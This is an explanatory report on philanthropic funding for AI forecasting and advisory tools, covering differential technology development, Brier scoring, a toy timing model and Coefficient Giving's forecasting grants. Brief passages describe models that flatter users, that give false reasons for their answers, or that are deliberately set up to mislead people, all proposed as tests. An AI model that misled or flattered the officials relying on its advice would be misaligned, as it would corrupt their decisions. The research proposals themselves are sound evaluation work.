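# Funding AI forecasting and advisory tools ahead of dangerous AI capabilities

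## Background: building protective technology first, and scoring forecasts

Some AI researchers and philanthropic funders want early development of AI tools that forecast events, work through scenarios and advise on strategy. They hope that governments, companies and researchers will already be using these tools by the time AI systems can do serious harm. The plan is based on differential technology development, the idea that people can change the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they guard against. It also uses judgmental forecasting, the practice of assigning probabilities to future events and later checking them against what happened. Both ideas are older than these AI systems and don't depend on AI.

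### Changing the order

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave differential technology development its name. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could destroy itself or ruin its prospects for good, starts from a gloomy premise about bans. If a technology is feasible and there is money in it, somebody will probably build it, because the world has many independent powers and not much surveillance. For ozone-destroying chemicals, a leaky ban may be all anyone can get. For a weapon that copies itself, a single breach could be the end. What people can influence, Bostrom argued, is how fast each technology comes and perhaps in what sequence. So they should hold back the dangerous ones and hurry along the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. (The name dates from this paper, though the concept does not, as Nielsen (2024) notes.)

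In Bostrom's biological example, the benefit of faster progress depends on which technology arrives first. Suppose that a small laboratory will be able to engineer a pathogen that starts a pandemic in ten years, but a good vaccine platform, meaning a production method that makers can adapt to a new virus within weeks, is twelve years away. The world would be exposed for two years. Funding that brings the platform forward by three years would remove that gap, and funding that brings it forward by one year would halve it. But if the platform was going to arrive in year five anyway, getting it in year two would do nothing against this threat.

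Delaying the pathogen by two years would close the gap just as well, but it would require more cooperation. A foundation can fund vaccine research tomorrow without asking anybody, whereas a delay lasts only as long as every laboratory able to do the work holds off. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that has done much to shape the current proposal, similarly argues that people can often speed up a helpful AI application on their own, while delaying a dangerous capability may take consensus.

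The word "often" matters because, although developers can build the vaccine platform without anyone's agreement, regulators still have to approve the vaccines and hospitals have to stock them.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's few paragraphs into something closer to a policy tool. Their precedent is climate policy, where the push for low-emission technology shows that relative timing can reduce a harm. Sandbrink and colleagues define four categories:

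- Risk-increasing technologies do insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as when a manufacturer builds screening software into a DNA synthesiser.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology alone and cut the risk from outside, as a vaccine does.
- Substitute technologies bring similar benefits at less risk, as a wind farm does in place of a coal plant.

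AI tools for forecasting and advice would mostly count as defensive, because they help people anticipate threats without changing the dangerous AI systems themselves.

Building protective technology first works only if someone can tell in advance which technologies are protective and which are dangerous, and can then change when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues found both "sometimes viable". That is a modest finding, and the claims based on it became weaker over time. *Differential technology development*, which first appeared in October 2022, proposed the approach as a "principle" of responsible innovation. The December 2023 revision describes it as one lens among others and not a substitute for broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), also drops the original name.

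Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth having early includes superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that in the meantime superintelligence could speed up defences against other threats and "advise us on policy". People who invoke the idea of building protective technology first now usually put superintelligence among the technologies to delay, which shows how hard the sorting is. The case for AI advisory tools grew out of the same passage's recommendation of information technology and the enhancement of human intelligence, because they can make people smarter "individually and collectively".

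### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted a version of the idea since late 2023 under the label "d/acc", which Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) expands as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He adds a political aim to the idea. He wants defences that do not give more power to a central authority, because he thinks central authorities are often a source of risk themselves.

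He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, imply a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus. Most people do nothing beyond relying on filtered air, and about 60% follow a basic routine of masking when the tester beeps and staying home when they test positive. This brings transmission below one new infection per case, and the disease dies out in two months without anyone banning anything. The public forecast is one of the defences, because people can use it to judge when to start worrying.

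Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, does not think it is sufficient on short timelines. The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They said the world could build all of these protective technologies if it had fifty years, but it might have only three years until AI matches humans generally and three more until superintelligence, so it also has to slow down harmful technology. In response, Buterin set out what he would support if the danger were high and close. He would begin with legal liability, mainly for the users of AI systems but also for those who deploy and develop them. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

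*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the assumption that innovation alone will put defenders ahead. It uses the term "naive defensive acceleration" for the belief that safety is mainly a matter of inventing better defences faster. The criticism is serious for tools meant only to inform decisions, since a forecast can't protect anyone if nobody reads it.

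### The tools

Applying the idea to AI involves a further choice about what to speed up or slow down. Lizka Vaintrob, who wrote the Forethought essay with Owen Cotton-Barratt, distinguishes paradigms, the basic ways developers build AI, from applications, the ways people use it. The proposal is to speed up applications. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* therefore places it within differential technology development, as the part that accelerates helpful AI applications and leaves the slowing down to others.

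"AI for epistemics" is the common name for AI systems and tools that help people find out what is true and reason well. Forethought includes forecasting, fact-checking and help with hard philosophical questions in this category. The *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, adds programs that trace a claim to its original source, programs that identify an argument's premises and gaps, and "arbitrators" that help opponents turn a disagreement into bets. It also covers research on the models themselves, such as whether they flatter users or contradict themselves.

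This report covers three kinds of tools, for forecasting, scenarios and strategic advice. An example can show how they differ. A health minister hears that several poultry workers have caught a new strain of bird flu.

A forecasting tool answers questions such as "How likely are a hundred human cases by the end of March?" The central product is the AI forecaster, which researches the question and returns a probability or a range. Supporting tools build quantitative models, explain the reasoning behind a forecast, or break a vague worry ("Will this get bad?") into things people can measure.

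With a scenario tool, the minister describes a possible future and gets back concrete events and decision points, such as a neighbouring country closing its border or a vaccine factory failing an inspection. The tool might also run the scenario as a simulation, or "wargame". The scenario need not include any probabilities.

An advisory tool compares courses of action. For example, it could help the ministry decide whether to close live-bird markets, vaccinate farm workers, or wait a week for better data. On a podcast with Vaintrob, host Fin Moorhouse imagined a government early in the Covid pandemic asking trusted AI advisers what the country should do and receiving a well-evidenced report that flagged ventilation as really important.

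Forecasts are the easiest of these outputs to check, because by the end of March everyone knows whether there were a hundred cases. Scenarios are harder, since one that includes a border closure can be useful even if the border stays open. Advice is harder still, because the minister takes one course and never sees how the others would have gone. Much of the hard evidence about such tools therefore concerns forecasting, so this section explains how people score forecasts.

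### Judgmental forecasting

Weather services and trading firms forecast from large sets of structured data. Judgmental forecasting is for questions that lack such data and therefore require judgment, such as those about a new technology or a kind of war that has never happened. Forecasters give numerical probabilities because words are too vague to score. Coefficient Giving points out that "probably" might mean 60% or 90%.

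From the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from political experts and compared them with what happened. The average expert did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a public forecasting tournament on world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, entered thousands of volunteers and won. After each year, the project gave roughly its top 2% the title of superforecaster. Most of them stayed well ahead in later years, which is hard to explain by luck. Researchers now use superforecasters as the human standard for measuring AI forecasters.

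Good forecasters are calibrated, which means that about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance happen. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. If five of ten questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 50% on every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely. A better forecaster might say 80% on five of the questions, four of which turn out "yes", and 20% on the other five, one of which does. These forecasts are just as well calibrated and far more informative.

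### The Brier score

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, captures both qualities in one number. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.25 by saying 50% to every question, whatever happens. Of the two forecasters above, the uninformative one scores 0.25 and the informative one 0.16.

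Because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

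The score depends heavily on the questions, because anyone can get close to zero by forecasting that governments will not fall next week. Comparing forecasters is therefore meaningful only when they answer the same questions at the same time. Some publications, including those from Tetlock's tournaments, add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so their scores are twice what they would be under the formula used here.

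The score also changes very little when a forecaster misjudges how close a probability is to 0% or 100%. If a disaster has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error worsens the score by less than one ten-thousandth of a point on average. But that tenfold difference may determine how much is worth spending to prevent the disaster.

### Forecasts about choices

Knowing that something is 60% likely often gives a decision-maker little to act on. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals therefore asked for forecasts that could guide action, including conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a forecaster might say there is an 80% chance that emissions fall by a quarter within ten years if parliament passes a carbon tax, and a 30% chance if it doesn't.

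A parliament willing to pass a carbon tax would probably also close coal plants, and the closures might account for most of the 50-point difference. A causal forecast estimates what the action itself would change. With everything else about that parliament held fixed, the tax might raise the chance by 15 points.

A minister choosing a policy needs a causal forecast of its effect, which is harder to score than a conditional forecast. A conditional forecast gets a Brier score if its condition is met and is void otherwise. Scoring a causal forecast about a tax would require observing the same country both with and without the tax. Randomised trials can get around this problem for a medicine or a school programme by comparing many patients or schools, but a country has only one national parliament.

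## The case for building the tools early

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build most useful AI applications before long, with or without charities' involvement. Their argument for building some of them sooner has three premises. First, some AI applications help people see dangers coming and deal with them. Second, outsiders can bring those applications forward, usually by months. Third, while AI is improving fast, a few months can decide whether a protective capability arrives before or after the dangerous one it guards against.

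### Seeing dangers coming

Forethought's first premise is that people handle a new challenge better if they can see it coming and have good ideas about what to do. Forecasts of new technologies and their strategic consequences would give people more time to prepare. A trusted forecaster could also bring rivals' expectations closer together. If one government thinks AI systems will be able to shut down a power grid unaided within a year, and another thinks this is a decade away, they will struggle to agree on any rules. If both trust an AI forecaster with a long track record, and it gives a 40% chance within three years, they at least have a shared estimate to start negotiating from.

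Hardly anyone with power wants AI systems to take over or humanity to die out. So if either happens, Lukas Finnveden expects the main cause to be "unforced errors" by people who underestimated the danger (*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, Forethought, 2024). Finnveden's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to hold well-calibrated beliefs about that risk.

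That is one person's guess about the value of having good beliefs, and even a good tool can deliver only part of that value. A company may also understand the danger and continue because it expects its competitors to. The second group of applications in Forethought's essay addresses this problem with coordination tools, such as AI negotiators and systems for verifying treaties. A third group targets individual risks, for example by automating AI safety research or catching attempts to synthesise dangerous viruses.

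One of the best arguments for leaving the hard questions about advanced AI until later is that AI will help people answer them, an argument Finnveden takes seriously in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024). But this works only if the help comes before the trouble, and nobody knows whether it will. In a footnote, Finnveden suggests why it might not. Current training methods work best where feedback is plentiful, and inventing a frightening technology probably offers better feedback than working out a policy for it. For example, developers can test a model's software immediately by running it, but they may never learn whether a treaty it drafted would have worked.

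Forecasts are easier to check than advice, so developers can train a forecasting tool on whether its own predictions were right, at least for short-term forecasts. If some of the tools arrive too late, they are more likely to be the advisory ones.

### How far the dates can move

Forethought thinks it might be possible to bring important applications forward by a few weeks or months if they are obviously profitable or fashionable. The gain might be many months or even years, though not decades, for applications that make little money, that few people have thought of, or that are held up by something other than AI. These figures are judgments, and Forethought gives no data for them.

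Vaintrob gave some reasons on the podcast. Models often have the abilities an application needs months before anyone builds a usable version. At the time, founders and investors were pursuing only a small part of what AI had made possible. And some of the users who matter most for avoiding catastrophe, such as government officials, don't spend much on software, so companies have little reason to serve them first.

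The conversation dates from early 2025, but a year later there was still a gap between what models could do and what people had built with them. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden (2026) wrote that model quality had been the main constraint two years earlier. By April 2026, they were fairly confident that developers could already build several very useful tools but had not done so.

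A head start can also disappear. In its appendices, Forethought concedes that large and lasting boosts will be hard to get, because companies may do the same work anyway and the next generation of models may make it pointless. It thinks a short-lived boost is still worth having if it comes at a crucial time or if the gain compounds. As an example of the first case, Vaintrob describes an improvement that lasts only from one GPT model to the next, during months when people face serious decisions. In the second case, people who have a good forecaster early can use it to collect data or automate forecasting research, which brings forward the system that replaces it.

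### A toy model of timing

Forethought argues that small shifts in timing could matter for two reasons. When AI improves quickly, a user who lags a few months behind the best models is working with a much weaker tool. A small boost could also reverse the order in which two capabilities arrive. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the second reason.

Suppose that a dangerous capability will arrive within the next 24 months, with every date equally likely. A tool protects people only if it is already in use by then. Left alone, the tool will come into use in month 12, so it has a 12-in-24 chance of being in time, or 50%. A grant that brings it forward to month 9 raises the chance to 15 in 24, or 62.5%. The grant has bought 12.5 percentage points. In general,

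gain = s / W

where s is the speed-up and W is the length of the window, both in months. Each month of speed-up buys a 1-in-24 chance, or about 4 points, of being in time when the tool would otherwise have been late. The tool's original date drops out of the formula, provided that it falls inside the window.

Here is the gain in percentage points for other speed-ups and windows, again for a tool that would otherwise come into use in month 12:

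| Speed-up | 12-month window | 24-month window | 5-year window | 10-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 months | 25 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 |

Some of these are large numbers for the price of a grant. Even two points would be a bargain if the tool really could prevent a catastrophe. But the table makes the speed-up and the window look like the things that matter, and they are stand-ins for something else. The gain is the probability that the dangerous capability arrives in exactly those months that the grant has won, after the tool's new date and before its old one:

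gain = P(t − s < T ≤ t)

Here T is the date of the dangerous capability and t is the tool's original date. The simple formula holds only because the danger in the model is equally likely to arrive at any point in the 24 months. If it were instead certain to arrive in the last six, and equally likely at any point in them, moving the tool from month 12 to month 9 would achieve nothing, because the tool would be in time either way. Moving it from month 21 to month 18 would raise the chance that it is ready in time by 50 percentage points. The formula also depends on the danger arriving within two years. If the chance of that is only 30%, the 12.5-point gain falls to under 4 points.

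A more serious problem is that the two dates aren't independent, because better general models tend to bring both the dangerous capability and the tool closer. Suppose both depend on the same new model, which might come out at any time. Somebody will get the dangerous capability out of it two months after its release, and somebody will build the tool after four. The tool will then be two months late whenever the model comes out. Speeding it up by one month wouldn't help, but speeding it up by three would raise the chance of having it in time from 0 to 100%. If the tool were already going to be two months early, speeding it up by three months wouldn't change that chance at all.

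The advocates' case is strongest when a tool would otherwise arrive slightly late and the grant is large enough to make up the delay. Finnveden's point about feedback is a reason to expect tools to be late, but Forethought does not estimate how late any of them will be.

People could try to forecast the gap itself. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public*, a 2026 post by a staff member of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, lists the order of AI capabilities among the questions most worth forecasting. If AI that reasons wisely about the long term will come before AI that transforms the world, people can concentrate on reaching a stable position and leave the long-term questions until the wiser AI arrives. If it will come afterwards, they should work now to speed up its development. According to the post, forecasting a question like this takes something closer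 to a research project than the few hours forecasters usually spend.

Faster AI progress shortens the window before dangerous capabilities arrive, but it raises the value of a grant only if the time the grant saves doesn't shrink at the same rate. If a tool needs 12 months of development and a grant cuts that by a quarter, the grant saves three months, or 12.5% of a 24-month window. If AI then doubles the pace of everything, the tool needs six months and the grant saves one and a half, which is still 12.5% of the new 12-month window. Some steps may not speed up with AI, such as a ministry's approval process or the year a forecaster needs to build up a year's record.

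The speed-up also depends on when staff can start using the tool. If a grant gets the tool ready in month 6 instead of month 12, but the ministry doesn't clear it for staff until month 11, they get it only one month earlier, which is worth 4 points rather than 25.

### Four levers

To create an AI application, developers train a model using learning algorithms, data and computing power, then adapt it to a task, build a product around it and find users. Forethought sees a way to intervene at nearly every stage. It excludes learning algorithms because better algorithms would usually speed up all applications, including dangerous ones.

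The first way to speed up development is to improve the data and the methods for grading a model's work. A good measure gives developers a target, and if a computer can do the scoring, a model can practise very quickly, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. Models can practise forecasting on past events, but developers need reliably dated records of events that weren't in the training data, since a model could otherwise recall the outcomes instead of forecasting them. On the podcast, Vaintrob suggested using developments in a tiny city that nobody tracks elsewhere, because big world events are too connected to everything else. Forethought thinks a funder might achieve more by offering a prize for better benchmarks (standard tests) than by collecting data directly. It would prefer benchmarks that don't also make models better at unrelated tasks.

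Developers can also get better forecasts from a finished model. A general model asked whether a ceasefire will hold until June may just give a number. A scaffold, which is software built around the model, can make it search the latest news, look up how long similar ceasefires lasted, argue both sides and average several attempts. Further training on resolved questions can teach it not to be overconfident. Vaintrob recalled a 2023 finding by the research group Epoch that improvements of this kind could help as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing used to train the model. However, they are also the improvements most likely to lose their value when a new model is released.

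The third method is allocating computing power. As AI systems take over more research, a company will be able to change its research priorities by moving computing power from one project to another, which also changes what money can buy. An AI company could, for example, reserve 1% of its computing power for automated research on forecasting, or run a thousand forecasts on the risks of its next model before releasing it. Unlike most of Forethought's methods, this one requires a foundation to persuade the people who run a company's computers, because it can't reassign them itself.

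Some barriers to adoption have little to do with AI. A defence ministry may refuse to enter its questions on a company's website, so a forecasting tool that runs on the ministry's own machines could be more useful to it than a more accurate one. Other users may need a simpler interface or a brand they trust. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that a widening gap would leave it unable to respond to AI's gravest dangers.

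Vaintrob worried about adoption throughout the podcast. When Moorhouse asked what people might later wish they had started sooner, Vaintrob named the slow work of building interest in a kind of application and changing institutions that would otherwise get in the way. In the toy model's terms, faster AI doesn't shorten the months this work takes. One way around the problem is to improve products that people already use, for instance by testing whether people are better informed after talking to a chatbot. Another is to build for particular decision-makers who have asked for help.

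### What better models will overtake

In 2024, Finnveden expected that much of the work that improves AI forecasts in the short run would no longer matter after a couple of years, for two reasons. First, general methods that use more computing tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson. Second, big companies would do some of the work better because they badly want the results for other purposes.

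Scaffolds with fixed steps are vulnerable to the bitter lesson, the tendency of general methods that use more compute to outperform hand-designed ones. For example, a programmer might make an AI forecaster begin every question with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Finnveden expects future AI forecasters to use base rates when they help, as good human forecasters do. Companies already have strong reasons to build agents that can work for longer and to learn how to train models on machine-written text, so Finnveden would leave both to them.

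Most of the work that Finnveden expects to last produces data or tests, which become more useful as computing gets cheaper. His favourite examples include AI systems that write forecasting questions and later look up the answers. In 2024 he worried that the models weren't quite good enough for this, but FutureSearch has since built a system whose questions resolve without problems more often than those on Metaculus, a large public forecasting site.

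Finnveden also recommends work on "past-casting", in which a model forecasts events that have already happened but that it has never read about. This is tricky because if a newspaper updates an old article after the event, the model may find the answer in it. Halawi and colleagues, who built an early AI forecaster, let it search only a few websites with trustworthy dates, which excluded most of the web. Mistaking a new article for an old one is worse than the reverse, because it can reveal the answer rather than just withhold a little evidence.

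A more ambitious method is to train a model on text in the order in which people wrote it, so that the next text always comes from a period the model hasn't seen. The company has to commit to this before an expensive training run begins, so Finnveden wants small trials early to find out whether this ordering makes models worse.

Experiments on which kinds of AI argument lead people towards the truth, and which mislead them, are also urgent because they take time. Researchers can test a model on questions about the past three years by keeping data from that period out of its training, but people may already know the answers. Experiments on people therefore have to use questions that haven't been resolved yet, and researchers have to wait for the results.

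These pieces fit into Finnveden's picture of how future forecasters will learn:

- For questions about tomorrow's news, AI systems will write, answer and score so many questions that a forecaster can pick up habits too subtle to put into words.
- For questions one to twelve months ahead, there will be less data, but enough to compare ways of reasoning and teach the ones that work.
- Beyond a year there will be almost no outcomes to train on, so people will have to judge the reasoning themselves, using what they learned from the shorter questions.

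The last step works only if people can understand the lessons. A lesson such as "arguments from analogy tend to fail" would carry over to a ten-year forecast, but a 100,000-word prompt that improves the scores for no apparent reason might not. Finnveden also wants researchers to set up AI advisers that try to mislead people about the medium-term questions. If people are misled on those, they shouldn't trust an adviser on long-term questions.

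The decisions that most worry the advocates often depend on long-term forecasts and advice, where feedback is scarcest. By 2026 Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden thought that forecasting tools would improve without severe problems of this kind and that investors probably already wanted them. They suggested that the most useful thing to fund in forecasting might be data infrastructure, such as models with strict historical cut-offs. This is close to Finnveden's 2024 list and much narrower than a general call to build AI forecasters.

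Some people, including Finnveden, defend work that will only be useful for a short time. An impressive demonstration might persuade governments and AI companies to prepare, even if nobody uses its methods two years later. Finnveden was only "somewhat" convinced, and wondered whether officials would pay attention to a forecasting demonstration or just judge by how clever the latest model seemed, since judgmental forecasting had never caught on widely among humans. Finnveden thought AI forecasting would catch on more easily, because AI developers are already used to measuring things in numbers and users will have strong reasons to switch once the systems outperform human experts.

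An early start also gives a tool time to earn trust. An organisation that wants people to rely on its forecasts in five years should start publishing them now. People may also find it easier to agree on a method before they know which side it will favour.

### How many people should do this

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this today, and that more than half could reasonably do so once the applications are very important. They argue that many people can work on different applications at once, whereas people in policy often compete for the same few points of influence. They also expect AI systems to do a growing share of all important work, so people who steer those systems towards useful tasks will direct far more labour than their own.

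The 30% covers all three groups of applications, including automated safety research, so we can't infer from it how many people should build forecasters. Vaintrob called it "just a loose number" on the podcast and guessed that it would mean at least five times as many people as were then doing such work.

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar case but calls for only "a few hundred" thoughtful and entrepreneurial people to take up the work at this stage. This is because the field is immature, nobody is sure which projects will be useful, and some could do harm.

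## What philanthropic funders have paid for

Philanthropists had funded forecasting for about a decade when Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt made their case in 2025. Most of the traceable money went to human forecasting: tournaments, websites where volunteers post predictions, and research on how groups of people can predict better. The largest funder eventually put out a call for AI tools. The funder stopped taking applications in early February 2026, and less than three weeks later it announced that it was winding down its whole forecasting fund.

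### Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants

That funder was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It directs money for wealthy donors, above all Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy has made forecasting grants since 2015, including some for Tetlock's research. When its staff recommend a grant, they also often estimate how likely it is to achieve particular results, and later check whether it did.

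A team working on AI governance handled these grants at first. Benjamin Tereick joined to lead this grantmaking in August 2023, and in February 2024 *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick 2024) announced that forecasting had become its own focus area, with two full-time staff. The team wanted more decision-makers to use forecasts, and it wanted accurate forecasts on questions that could change their decisions. Tereick wrote that the team didn't yet know which type of project would do this best and expected to try several.

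Open Philanthropy had made some of its largest forecasting grants by then. In September 2021 it gave $7,993,780 over two years to a laboratory at the University of Maryland that does research for the intelligence agencies. The money was for two platforms that would help answer policymakers' questions, according to Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*. One was INFER, a site where the public can also forecast. Outsiders could see little of the results. In the comments on Tereick's announcement, one reader asked who read INFER's reports and whether the project had regular contact with senior officials. The forecaster Eli Lifland found the visible results of INFER and Metaculus underwhelming for the money, and doubted that private influence made up for it.

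The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has received the most money. In December 2022 it won the first of two grants worth $6,305,675 over three years for a new forecasting platform and experiments on forecasting methods, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*, which reproduces the funder's description. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists the next award as $10,080,000 over three years from February 2025. Part of it was for developing ways to forecast existential risks, and part was for estimating those risks and looking for early warning signs.

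In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. The participants expected AI models to get close to full marks on most existing tests within a few years. According to the institute's chief executive, this partly inspired Open Philanthropy, which funded the institute, to ask for proposals for better tests. The chief executive said this in a reply to Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

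Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $5.5 million to improve its forecasting site and related services, and made another grant of $2.75 million for the site. It also gave Sage, a small software developer, two grants of $550,000 each. One was for forecasting tools such as Fatebook, where people record and score their own predictions, and the other was for a website that explains what AI systems can do.

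Grants for AI forecasters were much smaller. In May 2025 FutureSearch received $356,000 to automate the writing of forecasting questions, on condition that the public could use the results for free. Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation* says the reasoning was that a shortage of good questions was holding back wider use of forecasting tools. FutureSearch has since built a system that writes such questions. Open Philanthropy also supported Mantic, another company that builds AI forecasters.

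Some forecasting money came out of the funder's separate budget for AI risk, and all of the following went to the Forecasting Research Institute:

- Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 to work with the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's lab on a benchmark of how well language models forecast.
- Open Philanthropy gave it $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts who forecast what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it and how it will affect the economy.
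- Open Philanthropy gave it $358,850 to define and forecast "tripwires", test results that would show that an AI system had become dangerous enough to need new precautions.

### The call for AI tools

The call for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning was larger in scale than earlier funding. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on proposals received by February 6, 2026. Typical grants would be $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years, so the money could have paid for between eight and a hundred projects.

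Anyone in any country could apply, but individuals and companies had to meet a higher standard than non-profits. Coefficient Giving's staff would judge how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could improve high-stakes decisions if it did. Applicants could improve their chances by showing that decision-makers had asked for the proposed work. Only a minority of the projects would deal directly with global catastrophes, because Coefficient Giving thought most good tools would also be useful for ordinary decisions.

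Coefficient Giving preferred tests of whether an AI forecaster's answers are relevant to a decision, which nobody had worked out how to score. It did not prioritise tests of accuracy, because three good ones already existed. It also expected AI forecasters to match or beat the best human ones soon, and by November 2026 specialised ones did so on standard questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026). Coefficient Giving wanted to prepare for a time when forecasts would be easy to produce and the difficulty would be getting the right ones to the right people.

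In the half of its call about sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving wanted researchers to look for subtle faults, because it guessed that companies would leave these unfixed. Customers notice when a model invents a court case, so companies will fix that. They have less reason to fix a slight bias that doesn't lose them sales, even if judges and ministers rely on the model.

For example, researchers could check whether a model can explain its own answers. If a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and, when asked why, cites the applicant's low income, the researchers could double the income and ask again. If the model still advises refusal, income wasn't the real reason. Coefficient Giving wanted researchers to post the results of such tests on public websites and update them for each new model, hoping that AI companies would compete to do well.

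The funder was less sure of this half than of the forecasting half, where it expected to fund more projects. It also considered whether the grants might speed up AI development, and judged that at this scale they would probably do more good than harm.

### How the fund ended

Applications closed on schedule. Coefficient Giving's notice on February 7 still left open the possibility of reopening the call. On February 25 it announced that it was winding down the programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund. Staff would continue evaluating the proposals they had, but they expected to fund fewer projects than planned. Coefficient Giving lists the fund as inactive from March 30. It had promised applicants a reply within six to eight weeks, so someone who applied on the last day could have expected one between March 20 and April 3.

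Coefficient Giving has not published a reason. There also doesn't seem to be a public list of the grants it made under the call, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $8–10 million it spent or which tools it funded.

Coefficient Giving wasn't short of money. On March 12, between the announcement and the closure, *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that it had directed over $1 billion in 2025, its highest total ever and more than 50% above the previous year's. Berger planned another significant increase in 2026. Even at $10 million, the call would have cost less than 1% of a year's giving. So the closure was a choice. The staff may have been disappointed with the results of forecasting grants, or thought that investors would now pay for AI forecasters. They may also have decided to treat forecasting as a means to other goals rather than as a goal with its own budget.

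Later events fit the last of these best, though they don't rule out the others. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Its AI budget had already paid for the expert panel and the tripwires. One commenter on Abramovitch's post thought the new arrangement would make forecasting grants more useful, because staff would presumably hold them to the same criteria as other grants from the same fund. Abramovitch was glad that the forecasting fund had closed, but still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

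The change favours work that is specifically about AI. A panel that forecasts AI progress clearly fits a fund about AI. A general platform that also takes questions on elections and wars will find it harder to compete there, and a tool that helps a health ministry think through an outbreak may too.

Some people lost funding they had been counting on, including Nuño Sempere, who writes a newsletter about the forecasting world. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) told readers that a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed, and was using paid subscriptions to help decide whether to continue.

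### A fellowship for builders

The Future of Life Foundation, which helps people start new organisations, instead looked for builders first and let them work out what to build. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks, from July 14 to October 3, 2025, with a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from people in related fields. It was meant to fall between a research fellowship and a start-up incubator. Fellows would explore possible uses of AI, build prototypes, and then present them to potential funders, including the foundation itself.

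The foundation's reasons were close to Forethought's. It feared that leaders would misunderstand a fast-changing situation or fail to act together, so its scope included tools for reaching agreement as well as forecasting and other tools for finding out what is true.

Answering a reader's question on Forethought's newsletter, someone from the foundation said that fellows were continuing several of the 2025 projects after the fellowship, in several cases with the foundation's support. The foundation was considering more fellowships but hadn't decided. Another reader asked whether anyone was building tools for planning scenarios on demand, and was referred to deepfuture.now. Its developer is Gordon Brander, whom Sempere met at the fellowship. The tool asks users questions about a future they want to explore, then analyzes the forces at work and how they connect. By April 2026 people could try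 it or join a waiting list.

That is a reasonable return on a cheap programme, since even the top stipend was half of the smallest grant Coefficient Giving expected to make. But survival is a weak measure of a tool's success, because one enthusiastic developer can keep a prototype going for a long time without any minister or company ever using it for a decision.

### Smaller funders

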